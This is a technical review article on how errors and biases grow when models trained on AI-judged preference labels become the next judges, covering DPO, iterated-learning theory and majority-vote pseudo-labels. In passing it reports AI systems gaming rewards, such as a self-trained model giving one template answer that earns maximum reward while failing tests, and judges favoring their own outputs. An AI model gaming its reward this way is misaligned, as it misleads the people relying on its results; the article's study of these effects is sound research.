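# Error amplification when models trained on aggregated AI labels become the next labelers

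## How AI-labeled preference data produces the next labeler

Developers first train a large language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then train it further to give answers that people find good. Much of this later training uses comparisons, in which the better of two answers to the same prompt is marked. People did the marking at first, but human labor is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model instead. The newly trained model can then label the next batch, creating a labeling loop. One pass through the loop (generate answers, label them, train) is a round, which papers also call an iteration, cycle or generation. Labelers make mistakes, and researchers disagree about whether those mistakes grow, persist or fade over successive rounds.

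### From four answers to one preference pair

In this example, the prompt is "How do I keep basil alive on a windowsill?" The model in training, called the policy, writes four answers. A judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare answers, then scores each answer out of five. It does this three times because its scores for the same answer can vary. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used this method, but the answers and scores below are invented.

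| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: two sentences, correct | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |
| B: "water it regularly" | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 |
| C: a page with headings, correct | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 |
| D: how to freeze basil | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 |

Each average is an aggregated label, meaning a single label made from several judgments. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a preference pair, C over D, and answers A and B are not used further. If the highest and lowest averages had been equal, the prompt would have been dropped under this recipe.

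Suppose most people would have picked A, and C came out ahead because this judge gives long answers about half a point extra. Averaging three gradings by the same judge reduces random error but leaves this bias, because it affects all three. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) averaged eleven gradings, and in its early tests, using more than eleven gave similar or worse correlation with human judgments. Averaging also hides disagreement between gradings. Scores of 5, 5 and 2 give the same 4 as scores of 4, 4 and 4, so the training data don't show the doubt about the first answer.

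The pair can train the policy by two routes. In the older one the developer fits a reward model, a model that gives any answer a numerical score *r*, so that the scores reproduce the recorded preferences. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(C beats D) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(C) − r(D)))

C wins 73% of the time when it scores one point higher, and 88% when it scores two points higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for moving far from the starting model.

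*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate reward model. Under that penalty, the best policy was already known to multiply the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescale. Solving for the reward r gives β times the logarithm of (new probability / old probability), plus a constant for the prompt that cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The policy therefore already contains a reward model, and DPO fits it to the pairs directly. Each update raises the probability of C and lowers that of D, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks opposite to their labels. This means a mislabeled pair that the policy had ranked correctly also gets a large weight.

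### Closing the loop

The trained policy now uses the judge's prompt to grade the next batch. The half point for length carries over through the answers, because the policy now writes longer ones, so the next four candidates are longer on the whole. It can also carry over through the judge, if training has changed the weights that do the judging.

AI judges have many errors to pass on. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five high-quality reward models and found that known problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence all persisted, along with a bias toward the styles of particular models. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites earlier findings that language-model judges favor answers for their position, verbosity, and similarity to the judge's own output. The last bias matters most in a loop, where the judge grades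 its own output or that of a closely related model.

### Four choices that shape a loop

Developers can keep the judge fixed or let it change. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model once and freeze it. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on AI feedback, also uses a fixed reward model. Yuan and colleagues deliberately let the judge change, arguing that a frozen one limits what the policy can learn. A policy can still find and exploit weak spots in a frozen judge. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), which studies models that both produce and grade images, distinguishes this static exploitation from judge rewriting, in which the policy and judge share weights, so every policy update also changes the judge.

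Each round can start from the previous round's weights, which is continual training, or from the same initial weights every time, which is reset training and carries over only the data. The DPO formula shows how much this choice can matter. If a frozen judge slightly favors headings, it might pick them over an equally good plain answer 52.5% of the time, a reward gap of 0.1. With β at 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, a policy trained to the optimum would multiply the odds of headings by about 2.7. Under reset training, the odds would stay at 2.7 times their initial value after every round, while under continual training they would reach about 7 times after two rounds and 20 times after three. Real runs stop short of the optimum, so these numbers overstate the speed, but the effect compounds only under continual training.

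*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit that arithmetic. The researchers gave small models traits such as superstitious optimism, then ran many rounds of DPO with each model's own recent answers as the preferred ones. The traits grew reliably under continual training and mostly stopped growing when each round started afresh.

Human labels may enter the loop once or in every round. Yuan and colleagues prepared their first model with 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples, filtered by human rankings, and used no human data after that. Iterated RLHF instead re-anchors the loop by collecting new human preferences on the current policy's answers. This brings back the cost of human labeling, which the loop was meant to avoid.

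The remaining choice is whether the loop includes an external check, a test of correctness that does not rely on a model's judgment. A sum can be checked against a known answer and a program against its test suite, but the basil question has no such check. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, a survey of self-improving systems, ranks feedback signals from formal verifiers down to a model's assessment of itself, and reports that demonstrated improvement follows that ranking. The term "self-improving" does not indicate whether a loop has an external check. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any loop that runs without continuous human supervision, even one with outside teachers, reward models and verifiers.

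### Five effects and their measures

The simplest effect is inheritance, in which a policy takes on the judge's error in one round. Researchers measure it by comparing policies trained on different labels. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a policy trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on preferences from a rule of thumb about model size. The error can also be visible in the labels before any training. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, but 21 characters shorter after a length penalty was applied.

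Amplification is growth from round to round beyond that first inheritance, so detecting it requires a baseline and several later rounds. Roe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score each trait out of 100. They counted a run as amplifying if any round from the fourth on scored at least 15 points above the seed model, which was the model they had first trained to have the trait. They chose 15 points to exceed the noise in the scoring. One high round is enough to qualify, and the scorer is itself a language model, which is a weakness because researchers in this field worry about using language models as judges. Amplification can also happen without retraining. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) tracks models that revise their own text over ten steps, and compares each model's rating of its work with a score against reference answers. The gap between the two widened because the ratings rose much faster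 than the quality.

Drift means any systematic movement of judgments away from the original human standard. The natural way to measure it is to check, after each round, how well the judge agrees with human rankings held out of training. This test can mislead because it usually consists of human-written answers, while the judge grades model-written ones during training. The Meta-Rewarding paper names this mismatch as a likely reason why its judge's gains in human agreement did not last. Changes in the judge's scores can also signal drift, and tracking them requires no human rankings. Over two rounds, the same judge's average score for answers from one unchanged model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5.

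A bias is entrenched when it persists because the judge that could flag it shares it. One symptom is self-preference bias, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines as the tendency of models to favor their own responses when they act as judges. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measures the problem more directly with a coupling score, which is 1 minus the average gap between the reward used in training and the reward that the policy's own samples would have produced. A score of 1 means the average gap is zero, so the policy is effectively grading itself.

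Majority voting shows why high coupling does damage. Suppose a policy answers an arithmetic problem ten times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the majority. If the majority is right, every reward is correct. If seven answers agree on a wrong result and two are right, the rule rewards the seven and denies the two, so nine of the ten reward decisions are wrong, and the error grows with the policy's confidence in the wrong result. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, builds in full coupling by defining reward as the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives to an answer.

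Homogenization is loss of variety in answers or judgments. Roe and colleagues track it with the branching factor, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible continuations. It can appear after a single round of heavy preference training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a "preference collapse" in which majority views gain further weight and responses become less diverse. In an extreme case from *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model trained for a long time on agreement with itself ended up giving one template answer to every prompt, which earned the maximum reward but failed the tests. Homogenization and trait growth need not happen together, though. In the runs by Roe and colleagues, the branching factor at first rose as the trait grew.

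### Reused labels and reused text

Model collapse, the better-known worry about AI data, comes from a different loop, in which models learn to imitate text generated by their predecessors. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that such models first lose the rare cases and later most of their variety. A toy version is to fit a bell curve to a hundred numbers, draw a hundred new ones from the fit, fit again, and repeat. Every fit is slightly off, so the center of the curve wanders with no preferred direction.

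In a labeling loop, a judge evaluates text before a model trains on it. The judge can reject bad text, which plain imitation cannot do, but it can also introduce the same bias every round. Over a hundred rounds, random errors of one step each move a process about ten steps from its start, while a constant bias of the same size moves it a hundred. Findings about model collapse therefore apply only in part. The loss of variety carries over, because the judge can only choose among the answers the policy writes, but the slow random drift is a poor description of a judge that consistently favors longer answers. Adding synthetic text to human text instead of replacing it has prevented collapse in experiments, but this remedy doesn't transfer neatly to labels, because old human labels may not cover a new policy's answers.

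Roe and colleagues ran both text loops and DPO loops. In the text loops, where models imitated documents written by their predecessors, growth was rare, appearing in 12 of 270 trials. The contrast with their DPO results is confounded because the text loops reset the weights each round and the DPO loops that amplified did not. Their DPO setup also had no judge, since the newer model's answer was always marked as preferred. The comparison is therefore better evidence about continual training than about the difference between labels and text.

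### Better judges, stronger biases

In early work, Yuan and colleagues found that their model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% of pairs to 80.4% and then 81.7% over two rounds of self-judging. The Meta-Rewarding team also reported a better judge, but the meta-judge used to train it, which was the same model comparing pairs of its own gradings, increasingly favored higher scores. After one round of training, it chose the grading with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. Tan and colleagues later found that when a policy rewards itself, reward errors accumulate and drift toward rewarding wrong answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that repeated rounds of DPO on freshly labeled answers strengthened formatting biases more than one round with the same labeling budget. By contrast, Roe and colleagues found that most traits held steady or decayed outside continual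 DPO.

Part of this conflict arises because the groups measured different things. Agreement with people averages over all kinds of error, while a trait score tracks one. If training reduces a judge's errors from 21 random ones per 100 pairs to 18 that nearly all favor the longer answer, its agreement with people improves, but the policy that learns from it will still become wordier.

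## Why judgments passed from model to model drift toward the learner's prior

In a labeling loop that receives no new human labels after the first round, the first judge learns from people and each later judge learns from another judge's labels. Linguists and psychologists call this arrangement iterated learning. A learner sees some examples, infers a rule that could have produced them, and uses the rule to produce new examples for the next learner, who never sees the originals. The linguist Simon Kirby introduced the model in 2001 to explain how languages change. Children learn a language from adults who learned it the same way, so learners' habits can shape it again in each generation. A rule for grading answers can pass from judge to judge in the same way.

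### The convergence proof

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what such a chain converges to. Their learners follow Bayes' theorem. Each learner starts with a prior, which gives every candidate rule a probability before the learner has seen any examples. The learner multiplies each rule's prior probability by the probability that the rule would have produced the examples it sees, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. It then draws one rule at random from the posterior, so it adopts a rule with a posterior probability of 70% seven times out of ten.

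Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before it adopts a rule. The prior includes anything that makes some rules easier to acquire than others, such as knowledge from other domains. For a language model, that would include whatever it learned from its original training text.

The proof uses the fact that each learner depends on the past only through its teacher. Mathematicians call such a process a Markov chain, and under mild conditions a Markov chain settles into one fixed distribution from any starting point. The remaining task is to find that distribution. Suppose a teacher's rule *h* follows the prior P(h). The labels *d* that it produces then have an overall probability P(d), which is also the number that the next learner divides by in Bayes' rule. The chance that the next learner ends up with rule *h* is therefore:

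Σ_d P(h|d) · P(d) = Σ_d P(d|h) · P(h) = P(h)

The two uses of P(d) cancel, and the probabilities of all possible labels under one rule add up to 1. So if one learner's rule is drawn from the prior, the next learner's is too, and the chain settles on that distribution. Over many rounds, the chance that a learner holds a given rule approaches that rule's prior probability, whatever the first learner saw, because the original examples are used only once and the prior is applied in every round.

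Giving each learner more examples slows the drift toward the prior but doesn't change the long-run result. Griffiths and Kalish simulated chains of learners choosing among 260 tiny artificial languages. With more examples per learner, a chain stayed with one language for longer, but each language's long-run share still matched its prior probability.

The theorem implies that a bias in a labeling loop can grow from its level in the human labels to its level in the model's own prior, but no further. This drift can also help, because a sound prior will gradually correct careless first labels.

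The theorem assumes that all learners share one prior, that each knows how its teacher's rule turns into examples, and that each learns only from the previous learner. Griffiths and Kalish relaxed the last assumption by letting each member of a very large population learn from a random other member, and found that the shares of the population holding each rule also converge to the prior. Chains of learners with different priors behave less predictably. In simulations, the learners with the most extreme biases often pulled the whole chain toward those biases.

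The chain must also be able to move between rules. If two rules disagree on every case and no learner makes a labeling mistake, each learner recovers its teacher's rule exactly, so the first teacher's rule persists.

### When learners pick the most probable rule

A learner can also adopt the most probable rule instead of drawing one at random. Statisticians call this maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, and it changes where the chain of learners ends up. Griffiths and Kalish show the difference with a choice between two languages, an example that applies easily to grading.

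Suppose a judge follows one of two rules, either "favor the longer answer" or "favor the more accurate answer". The rules agree on half of all answer pairs. A judge breaks its own rule on 5% of pairs, and each learner sees one labeled pair before choosing a rule. Every learner starts with the same prior, which gives the length rule a probability of 60%.

If learners sample, 60% of judges will eventually follow the length rule, as the theorem predicts. If they pick the most probable rule instead, about 95% will. Half the time, a learner whose teacher follows the accuracy rule sees a pair on which the two rules agree. That pair is not evidence for either rule, so the learner adopts the length rule, which the prior favors. The other half of the time, it adopts whichever rule matches the label, and 5% of those labels are mistakes. It therefore switches to the length rule 52.5% of the time. A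 learner whose teacher follows the length rule switches away only when it sees a mistake on a pair that separates the rules, which happens 2.5% of the time. The share of judges following the length rule settles where switches in the two directions balance.

A prior of 51% or 90% for the length rule would lead to the same 95%. A slight preference in the prior can therefore become almost universal practice. The amount of data each learner sees now affects the endpoint as well. In the simulations with 260 languages, four were built from reusable parts, and each had 64 times the prior probability of any of the other 256. MAP learners who saw one example adopted only those four. Learners who saw three examples sometimes adopted other languages, and those who saw ten did so more often.

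Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, can be interpreted as a form of MAP estimation. If so, the result for MAP learners, which is the less comforting of the two, is the closer match for a trained judge.

### How quickly the starting labels lose their influence

These results describe the end of a long chain, but the loops in the previous section ran for only a few rounds, so the speed of the drift matters more. *The evolution of frequency distributions* (Reali and Griffiths, 2009) studies a chain that passes on a frequency instead of a rule, and *Neutral Evolution* (Blythe, 2011) sets out the mathematics. For a judge, the frequency could be how often it picks the longer of two answers.

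The learner sees N labels and combines them with a prior that acts like A imaginary labels from before training. It then takes the average of its posterior as its new estimate:

new share = (wins for the longer answer + A × prior share) / (N + A)

Subtracting the prior share from both sides shows that, on average, each round multiplies the gap between the judge and the prior by N/(N+A).

Suppose people favor the longer answer in 50% of pairs, the model's prior share is 70%, N is 100 and A is 10. The first learner adds 7 imaginary wins to the 50 it observes and divides by 110, which gives 51.8%. Each round multiplies the gap to the prior by 100/110, or 0.909. After ten rounds, about 39% of the original 20-point gap remains, so judges favor the longer answer in about 62% of pairs. The speed of the drift depends heavily on the number of labels, as this table shows for the same prior weight of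 10.

| Labels per round (N) | Gap kept each round | Gap left after ten rounds | Rounds to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 100 | 90.9% | 39% | about 7 |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 91% | about 70 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | about 690 |

These are averages over many chains. In a single chain with 100 labels per round, chance moves the first learner's estimate by about 4.5 points, while the prior moves it by 1.8. Even after ten rounds, the expected drift of 12 points is only slightly larger than the typical random error of about 10. A developer who ran only one chain could easily miss the drift or mistake random error for it.

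The shape of the prior matters as well as its average. Blythe describes priors that favor an even split and priors that favor shares near 0 or 1. With the second kind, the average over many chains can stay at 50% while each chain ends up close to unanimous. A question on which people split 60 to 40 could then look settled to later judges. People show a mild version of this tendency. Morgan and Levy (2016) recount that Reali and Griffiths showed people two names for a new object, and on average they reproduced the more common name slightly more often than they had seen it. This small effect accumulated over generations.

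### Chains of people and of language models

Psychologists tested the convergence prediction on 288 students, arranged in 32 "families" of nine generations each. Students learned how the length of one bar on a screen related to the length of another, then answered test questions without feedback. Their answers became the training examples for the next student. The first student in each family learned a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairings. Twenty-eight families ended on a rising line, often within a few generations, three ended on a falling line, and one did not settle. Earlier research had found that people learn rising lines most easily, so the researchers could predict the usual endpoint before they ran the chains. A prior that mostly favors rising lines but allows others would produce this mix of outcomes, though nine generations are too few to confirm it.

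A chain that reliably ends at the learner's prior can also be used to measure that prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied this idea to GPT-4. In-context learning means that a model picks up a pattern from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In one task, GPT-4 read a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. A program then drew a random age between 1 and that prediction to show GPT-4 in the next round. The researchers ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task.

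The researchers checked the method on judgments about cause and effect, using a story about proteins that switch genes on or off. The chains settled by the seventh or eighth round. The researchers then asked GPT-4 for separate causal judgments and tested which prior best explained them. The recovered prior correlated with these judgments slightly better than a flat prior when the protein switched genes on (0.86 against 0.85), and more clearly better when it switched them off (0.79 against 0.72). In the second case, however, its average error was a little larger than the flat prior's. This modestly supports the claim that the chains had found GPT-4's real prior.

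The most relevant result for labeling comes from coin flips. GPT-4 saw ten simulated flips of a coin and estimated how many of another hundred would land heads. That estimate became the coin's probability of heads for the next ten flips. The chains started at 30%, 50% or 70% heads, and over 12 rounds most estimates moved close to 0 or 100%. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as a prior that favors extremes, similar to the one that human chains show. But small batches would cause some of the movement even without such a prior. If a learner copied the share of heads in each batch of ten, the chance that two flips of the coin differ would fall by about 72% on average over 12 rounds.

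Language models also change a shared vocabulary differently than people do. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of players an invented vocabulary for colored shapes and had them use it to identify objects. Some pairs were two people, some were two copies of Llama 3 70B with fixed weights, and some were one of each. The model pairs' vocabularies ended up with less variation than the human pairs', while the mixed pairs' vocabularies were closer to those of the human pairs. The experiment tested conversation between partners rather than a chain of teachers, but it suggests that a model's biases make a vocabulary more uniform even when its weights never change, and that a human participant can counteract this.

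*Language Model Evolution* (Ren et al., 2024) connected the theorem to models that learn from their own output. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), Ren and colleagues proved that repeated self-training steadily amplifies the biases in a model's prior, provided that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. Their experiments used in-context learning, where that condition is most plausible, so applying the result to a loop that retrains a judge's weights requires separate evidence.

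### Longer training sessions

Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, asked how a chain could keep its first teacher's rule indefinitely. Their remedy is to give each learner slightly more examples than the one before. For a finite set of *n* possible rules, the learner in round *t* needs this many:

m = (4 / d²) × ln(n × t / (ε × p))

Here *p* is the prior probability of the original rule, *d* measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much that rule's examples differ from those of its closest rival, and ε is the risk of losing the rule. On this schedule, every learner, however late in the chain, holds the original rule with probability at least 1 − ε.

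In the example of the two grading rules above, the number of labels needed in each round rises slowly. The formula gives about 38 labels in round one, 57 in round ten and 76 in round one hundred to preserve the accuracy rule, which has a prior probability of 40%, with a 5% risk of losing it. The number grows with the logarithm of the round, so each tenfold increase in rounds adds another 19 labels.

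Passing on a frequency is harder, because a learner can get it slightly wrong in endless ways. For one such continuous case, Chazelle and Wang prove that sessions are long enough if their length grows slightly faster than the round number. Near-logarithmic growth is again enough if learners can pick their teachers at random.

In the length example, ten sessions that grow from 100 to 1,000 labels in steps of 100 would keep 75% of the original gap, compared with 39% for ten sessions of 100. But ten equal sessions of 550 would use the same 5,500 labels and keep 84%. Growing sessions therefore suit a chain with no planned end, but dividing the labels evenly is better when the developer knows how many rounds the loop will run.

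This remedy preserves the first judge's mistakes as faithfully as its good judgments, because all the extra labels come from the previous judge.

### How far the theory applies to a trained judge

Fine-tuning a judge by gradient descent adjusts its weights until its outputs fit the labels, and the result depends on the starting weights and on how long training lasts. The judge doesn't compute a posterior or draw a rule from it. Guo and colleagues therefore describe the link between iterated learning and self-training as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. They add that the same dynamics appear in non-Bayesian learners that use gradient-based optimization, and cite Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017) for this. But that paper, *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, doesn't show this, because its experiment was on people learning an artificial language.

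Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021), reviewed in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), ran chains of 300 generations, each with ten small neural networks, that passed on the meanings of quantifiers, which are words like "most" or "at least three". Single networks learn monotone quantifiers more easily than others. "At least three" is monotone because it stays true as the count rises, unlike "an even number of". The chains started from random quantifiers, and the networks' preference for monotone ones grew stronger over the generations. So a chain can magnify a learning bias even when the learners aren't Bayesian, at least in networks far smaller than a language model.

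The theorem's ceiling applies only if all the learners share a prior. Reset training comes close to meeting this condition, which is why Guo and colleagues chose it. The ceiling no longer applies under continual training, because the prior itself changes. Roe and colleagues found that traits mostly stopped growing under reset training, as the theory would lead us to expect.

Large datasets weaken the pull toward the prior, as the table shows, but nobody has a reliable figure for A in a modern judge, and it probably varies by topic. N counts only the labels that bear on the question. If 1% of a batch of 10,000 labels concern medical advice, the judge learns its standard for medical advice from about 100 labels. With A = 10, that standard would lose over 60% of its distance from the prior in ten rounds. The standard for common questions would hardly move, so an overall agreement score could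 stay nearly flat while rare topics drifted.

The chain in the theorem also has no selection. Griffiths and Kalish warn that adding selection could easily break the link they found between iterated learning and statistical inference. In a labeling loop, the judge selects answers in every round. The policy also doesn't copy frequencies as a learner in the length example does, since DPO can turn a judge's slight preference for headings into a much stronger one in the policy. By the arithmetic in the table, a loop with 10,000 labels per round might therefore barely change its judge's standard and still change its answers a lot in a single round.

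## When repeated relabeling removes errors and when it compounds them

In the previous section's chains, each learner copies its teacher, and the first labels gradually lose their influence. Most labeling loops also aggregate judgments, and a majority vote discards the minority view in every round. Errors can then shrink or grow depending on the quality of the first judge.

### A three-judge vote, repeated

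The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. A judge compares two answers to a dosage question and picks the accurate one with probability *p*. Three such judges vote independently, and the majority verdict becomes the label. The panel is right when all three judges are right, which has probability p³, or when exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Together these give:

new p = 3p² − 2p³

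The next judge trains on many such labels and learns to give the correct label as often as the panel did. Three such judges then form the next panel. If each judge starts with a 0.70 probability of giving the correct label, that probability rises to 0.78, 0.88, 0.96 and 0.995 over four rounds. If it starts at 0.45, it falls to 0.43, 0.39 and 0.34, and is below 0.02 after seven rounds.

At exactly 0.50 the formula returns 0.50, but a small gap on either side of this threshold grows by about 50% per round. A larger panel has the same threshold but widens the gap faster. With eleven judges, a small gap grows to about 2.7 times its size each round, and 0.45 falls to 0.37 in one round, compared with 0.43 for the smaller panel.

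The probability shifts because the votes are combined into a single label. If the next judge trained on all the individual votes instead, its expected probability would stay at *p*, and the two-to-one splits would remain in the data.

Now suppose the judges share some errors, so that in one pair out of ten a feature such as the length of the wrong answer misleads all three. The panel is then right only 0.9 × (3p² − 2p³) of the time. The tipping point rises from one half to two thirds, and if p starts above it, p settles at five sixths instead of climbing to 1. If the feature misleads the panel in more than one pair out of nine, there is no tipping point, and the correct view eventually disappears even if the first judge is excellent.

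| Starting probability | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, independent errors | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| 0.45, independent errors | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 0.70, all misled in 10% of pairs | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 0.70, all misled in 20% of pairs | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

This assumes the next judge cannot tell the misleading pairs from the others, so the errors spread to the whole category. A judge that could tell them apart would become almost always right on ordinary pairs and always wrong on misleading ones.

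*A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility* (2026) describes the same kind of behavior in general terms. In its account of self-training, a model's capability changes in proportion to the quality of the training data minus the quality of the model's own output. If this difference grows as capability rises, there is a critical level below which a model degrades and above which it keeps improving. If the difference shrinks as capability rises, capability settles at a finite level wherever it starts.

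### Proofs about majority labels

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the tipping point for a single update. A policy answers a question *m* times, and DPO then treats the answers that match the majority as preferred. The proof assumes two possible answers, independent votes and a policy that stays fixed while it votes. The majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−2mγ²) if each vote is right with probability at least ½ + γ, and with probability at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²) if each vote is right with probability at most ½ − γ. With 65 votes, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time if the policy is right 70% of the time, and more than 99% of the time if the policy is right 30% of the time.

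More votes therefore remove sampling noise but not the policy's consistent mistakes. If the policy leans the wrong way on 20% of prompts, about 20% of the labels will be wrong however many votes it casts. Collecting more preference pairs doesn't remove that 20% from the bound on the trained model's error. The developer also can't find these prompts by looking for disagreement, because the votes agree just as much when the policy is firmly wrong as when it is firmly right. For this reason, Wang and colleagues' training method targets only the prompts where the vote is split.

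When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one only needs to be the most common. A policy that solves an arithmetic problem 30% of the time can still produce the right label if its wrong answers are scattered. A judge choosing between two essays must be right more than half the time, because all of its errors fall on the same wrong choice.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. It also describes how this error compounds, with each update making the popular wrong answer more common in the next vote.

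*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) reports five runs in which a model was fine-tuned on its own consensus answers. Accuracy on question types held out of training fell in every run, by 8.4 to 18.8 points when the model answered from a single rendering of each question. Where the original majority answer was wrong, fine-tuning further entrenched it, to a degree that varied with the generated dataset.

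Yet training on majority votes often works well. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite a run that raised one model's majority-vote accuracy on a mathematics test from 66.4% to 85.2%. Training that only reinforced each question's most popular answer couldn't have raised that accuracy. They explain that every update changes weights shared by all prompts. At practical batch sizes, a prompt's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt, and the rest comes from other prompts.

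A wrong label does lasting damage only if it pushes the weights the same way as other wrong labels. Thirty equal pushes add up to thirty times one push if they share a direction, but only about 5.5 times if their directions are unrelated. Correct labels share a direction, so their combined effect grows faster with batch size than that of scattered errors. Wilson and colleagues prove that if the errors also share a direction, the update stays partly misdirected at any batch size.

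Their measurements of models training on mathematics problems fit this account. One model's first training batch had 76 prompts with a wrong majority answer, but the update from the whole batch still raised the expected rate of correct answers on 82% of them. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same fraction by a single rule that targeted the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers destroyed it.

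Rewards from a learned reward model also performed measurably worse than true labels, because such a model favors the same kind of answer on every prompt. AI preference labeling resembles this case more than it resembles majority voting on mathematics problems, since a judge's bias toward length or headings recurs across prompts. Even in mathematics, training on true answers still produced better final results than training on majority votes, and Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail on widely held misconceptions and on prompts that training revisits many times.

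### The guarantee for self-rewarding models

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* gives a formal guarantee for a loop that has no outside signal and uses the policy's own log-probability as the reward. In each round, the policy generates *n* pairs of answers. A DPO-style update then fits the policy to the differences in reward, with a penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy.

The analysis follows a quantity called the policy condition number, κ, which is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the policy's most likely answer. If that answer always has a probability of 50%, κ is 2, and if it has 1%, κ is 100. A high κ describes an unsure policy. The paper proves that one round cannot reliably make such a policy confident unless *n* is large compared with κ. For *T* rounds, its main theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the most likely answer still has a probability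 of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share is at most:

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here κ₀ is the starting condition number, *c* is the lowest probability that any round's policy gives its top answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The last term is the effect of the starting policy, which shrinks exponentially with each round. With *n* at 10,000, *c* at 0.01 and κ₀ at 50, it falls from 7.1 after one round to 0.6 after three, while the term before it stays at 10.

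The theorem assumes that the set of models under consideration contains the ideal update, and that *c* and γ stay above zero in every round, including future ones. The second assumption already includes part of the stability that the theorem is meant to explain. For long answers, *c* is tiny. If each of 100 words has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.003%, and 1/√c is nearly 200.

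The definitions also weaken the claim that iteration overcomes a poor start. Because *c* covers the first round too, κ₀ is at most 1/c. The term that shrinks with each round is therefore never larger than the term that remains, so further rounds can improve the bound in this form by at most a factor of two. The paper's formula for the number of rounds needed, log(cκ₀) / log(1 + √(nc)), is never positive under these definitions.

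In the theorem, the optimal response is the one the policy itself finds most probable, whether or not it is correct. The theorem therefore guarantees concentration on what the model already favors, which improves the answers only if the favored answer is usually right. Suppose a policy gives a 60% probability to Sydney as the capital of Australia and 40% to Canberra. With a penalty strength of 1, each exact update squares both probabilities and rescales them, so Sydney rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. Canberra would have risen the same way if it had started at 60%.

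Whether the aggregated label is usually right is an empirical question. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of self-training sharpening and acknowledges that nothing guarantees in advance that a model's self-reward tracks its performance on a task. It takes the success of earlier self-improvement experiments as strong evidence that, in many settings, models know more than their typical answers show. That inference is reasonable for mathematics problems but weaker where the evidence of success comes from a judge that shares the model's preferences.

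### Keeping the old data

A labeling loop can discard old labels each round or keep them alongside the new ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches in linear regression, where a model fits noisy numerical labels and then relabels the same inputs, with fresh noise, for the next model. This setup resembles a labeling loop more than the paper's text experiments do, because the inputs stay the same and only the labels pass from model to model.

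If each batch replaces the last, the expected squared error after *n* rounds is *n* times that of a model fitted to the original labels alone. If the batches accumulate, it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times that error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Round *i* supplies 1/i of the training set at that point, so its noise is scaled by 1/i and its contribution to the squared error by 1/i².

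Accumulation also makes the training set larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider an intermediate case that replaces the old labels each round with a larger batch from the latest model. The error then grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is much slower than with fixed-size batches but still has no upper limit.

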